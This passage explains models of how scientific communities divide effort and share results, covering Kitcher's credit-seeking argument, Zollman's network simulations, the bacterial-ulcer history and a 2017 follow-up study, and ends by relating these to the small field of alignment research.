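The group does better if it splits between the two methods, but each scientist who asks only which method is more likely to work will choose the first. Kitcher suggested that ambition can help. If all ten use the first method, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit. A scientist who could succeed alone with the other method 9% of the time therefore has a selfish reason to switch, and switching also helps the group. This works only if the minority can get funding and would get credit for succeeding. Neural network researchers in the 1970s had trouble getting funding.

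In Kitcher's example everyone knows the odds, but Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied scientists who have to learn them. In his computer models, published in 2007 and 2010, each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently looks better and sees some colleagues' results. If the better method happens to give poor results early on and everyone sees them, they all abandon it, and nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. When scientists see results from fewer colleagues, some miss the poor ones and keep using the better method. These groups take longer to agree but are more often right.

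Zollman's example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach samples, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer's stain did not show the relevant species well. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize.

Zollman found that stubbornness can protect a good idea as poor communication does, because people who start with strong beliefs keep testing an idea that others have given up. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected can stay divided long after the evidence should have settled the matter. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that hearing less from colleagues helps only in hard cases, where the group is small, each study produces little data and the two methods are nearly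 equal. When evidence is plentiful, scientists do better if they share everything. Much of alignment research looks more like the hard cases, since the field is small and today's experiments reveal little about the systems that worry people most.
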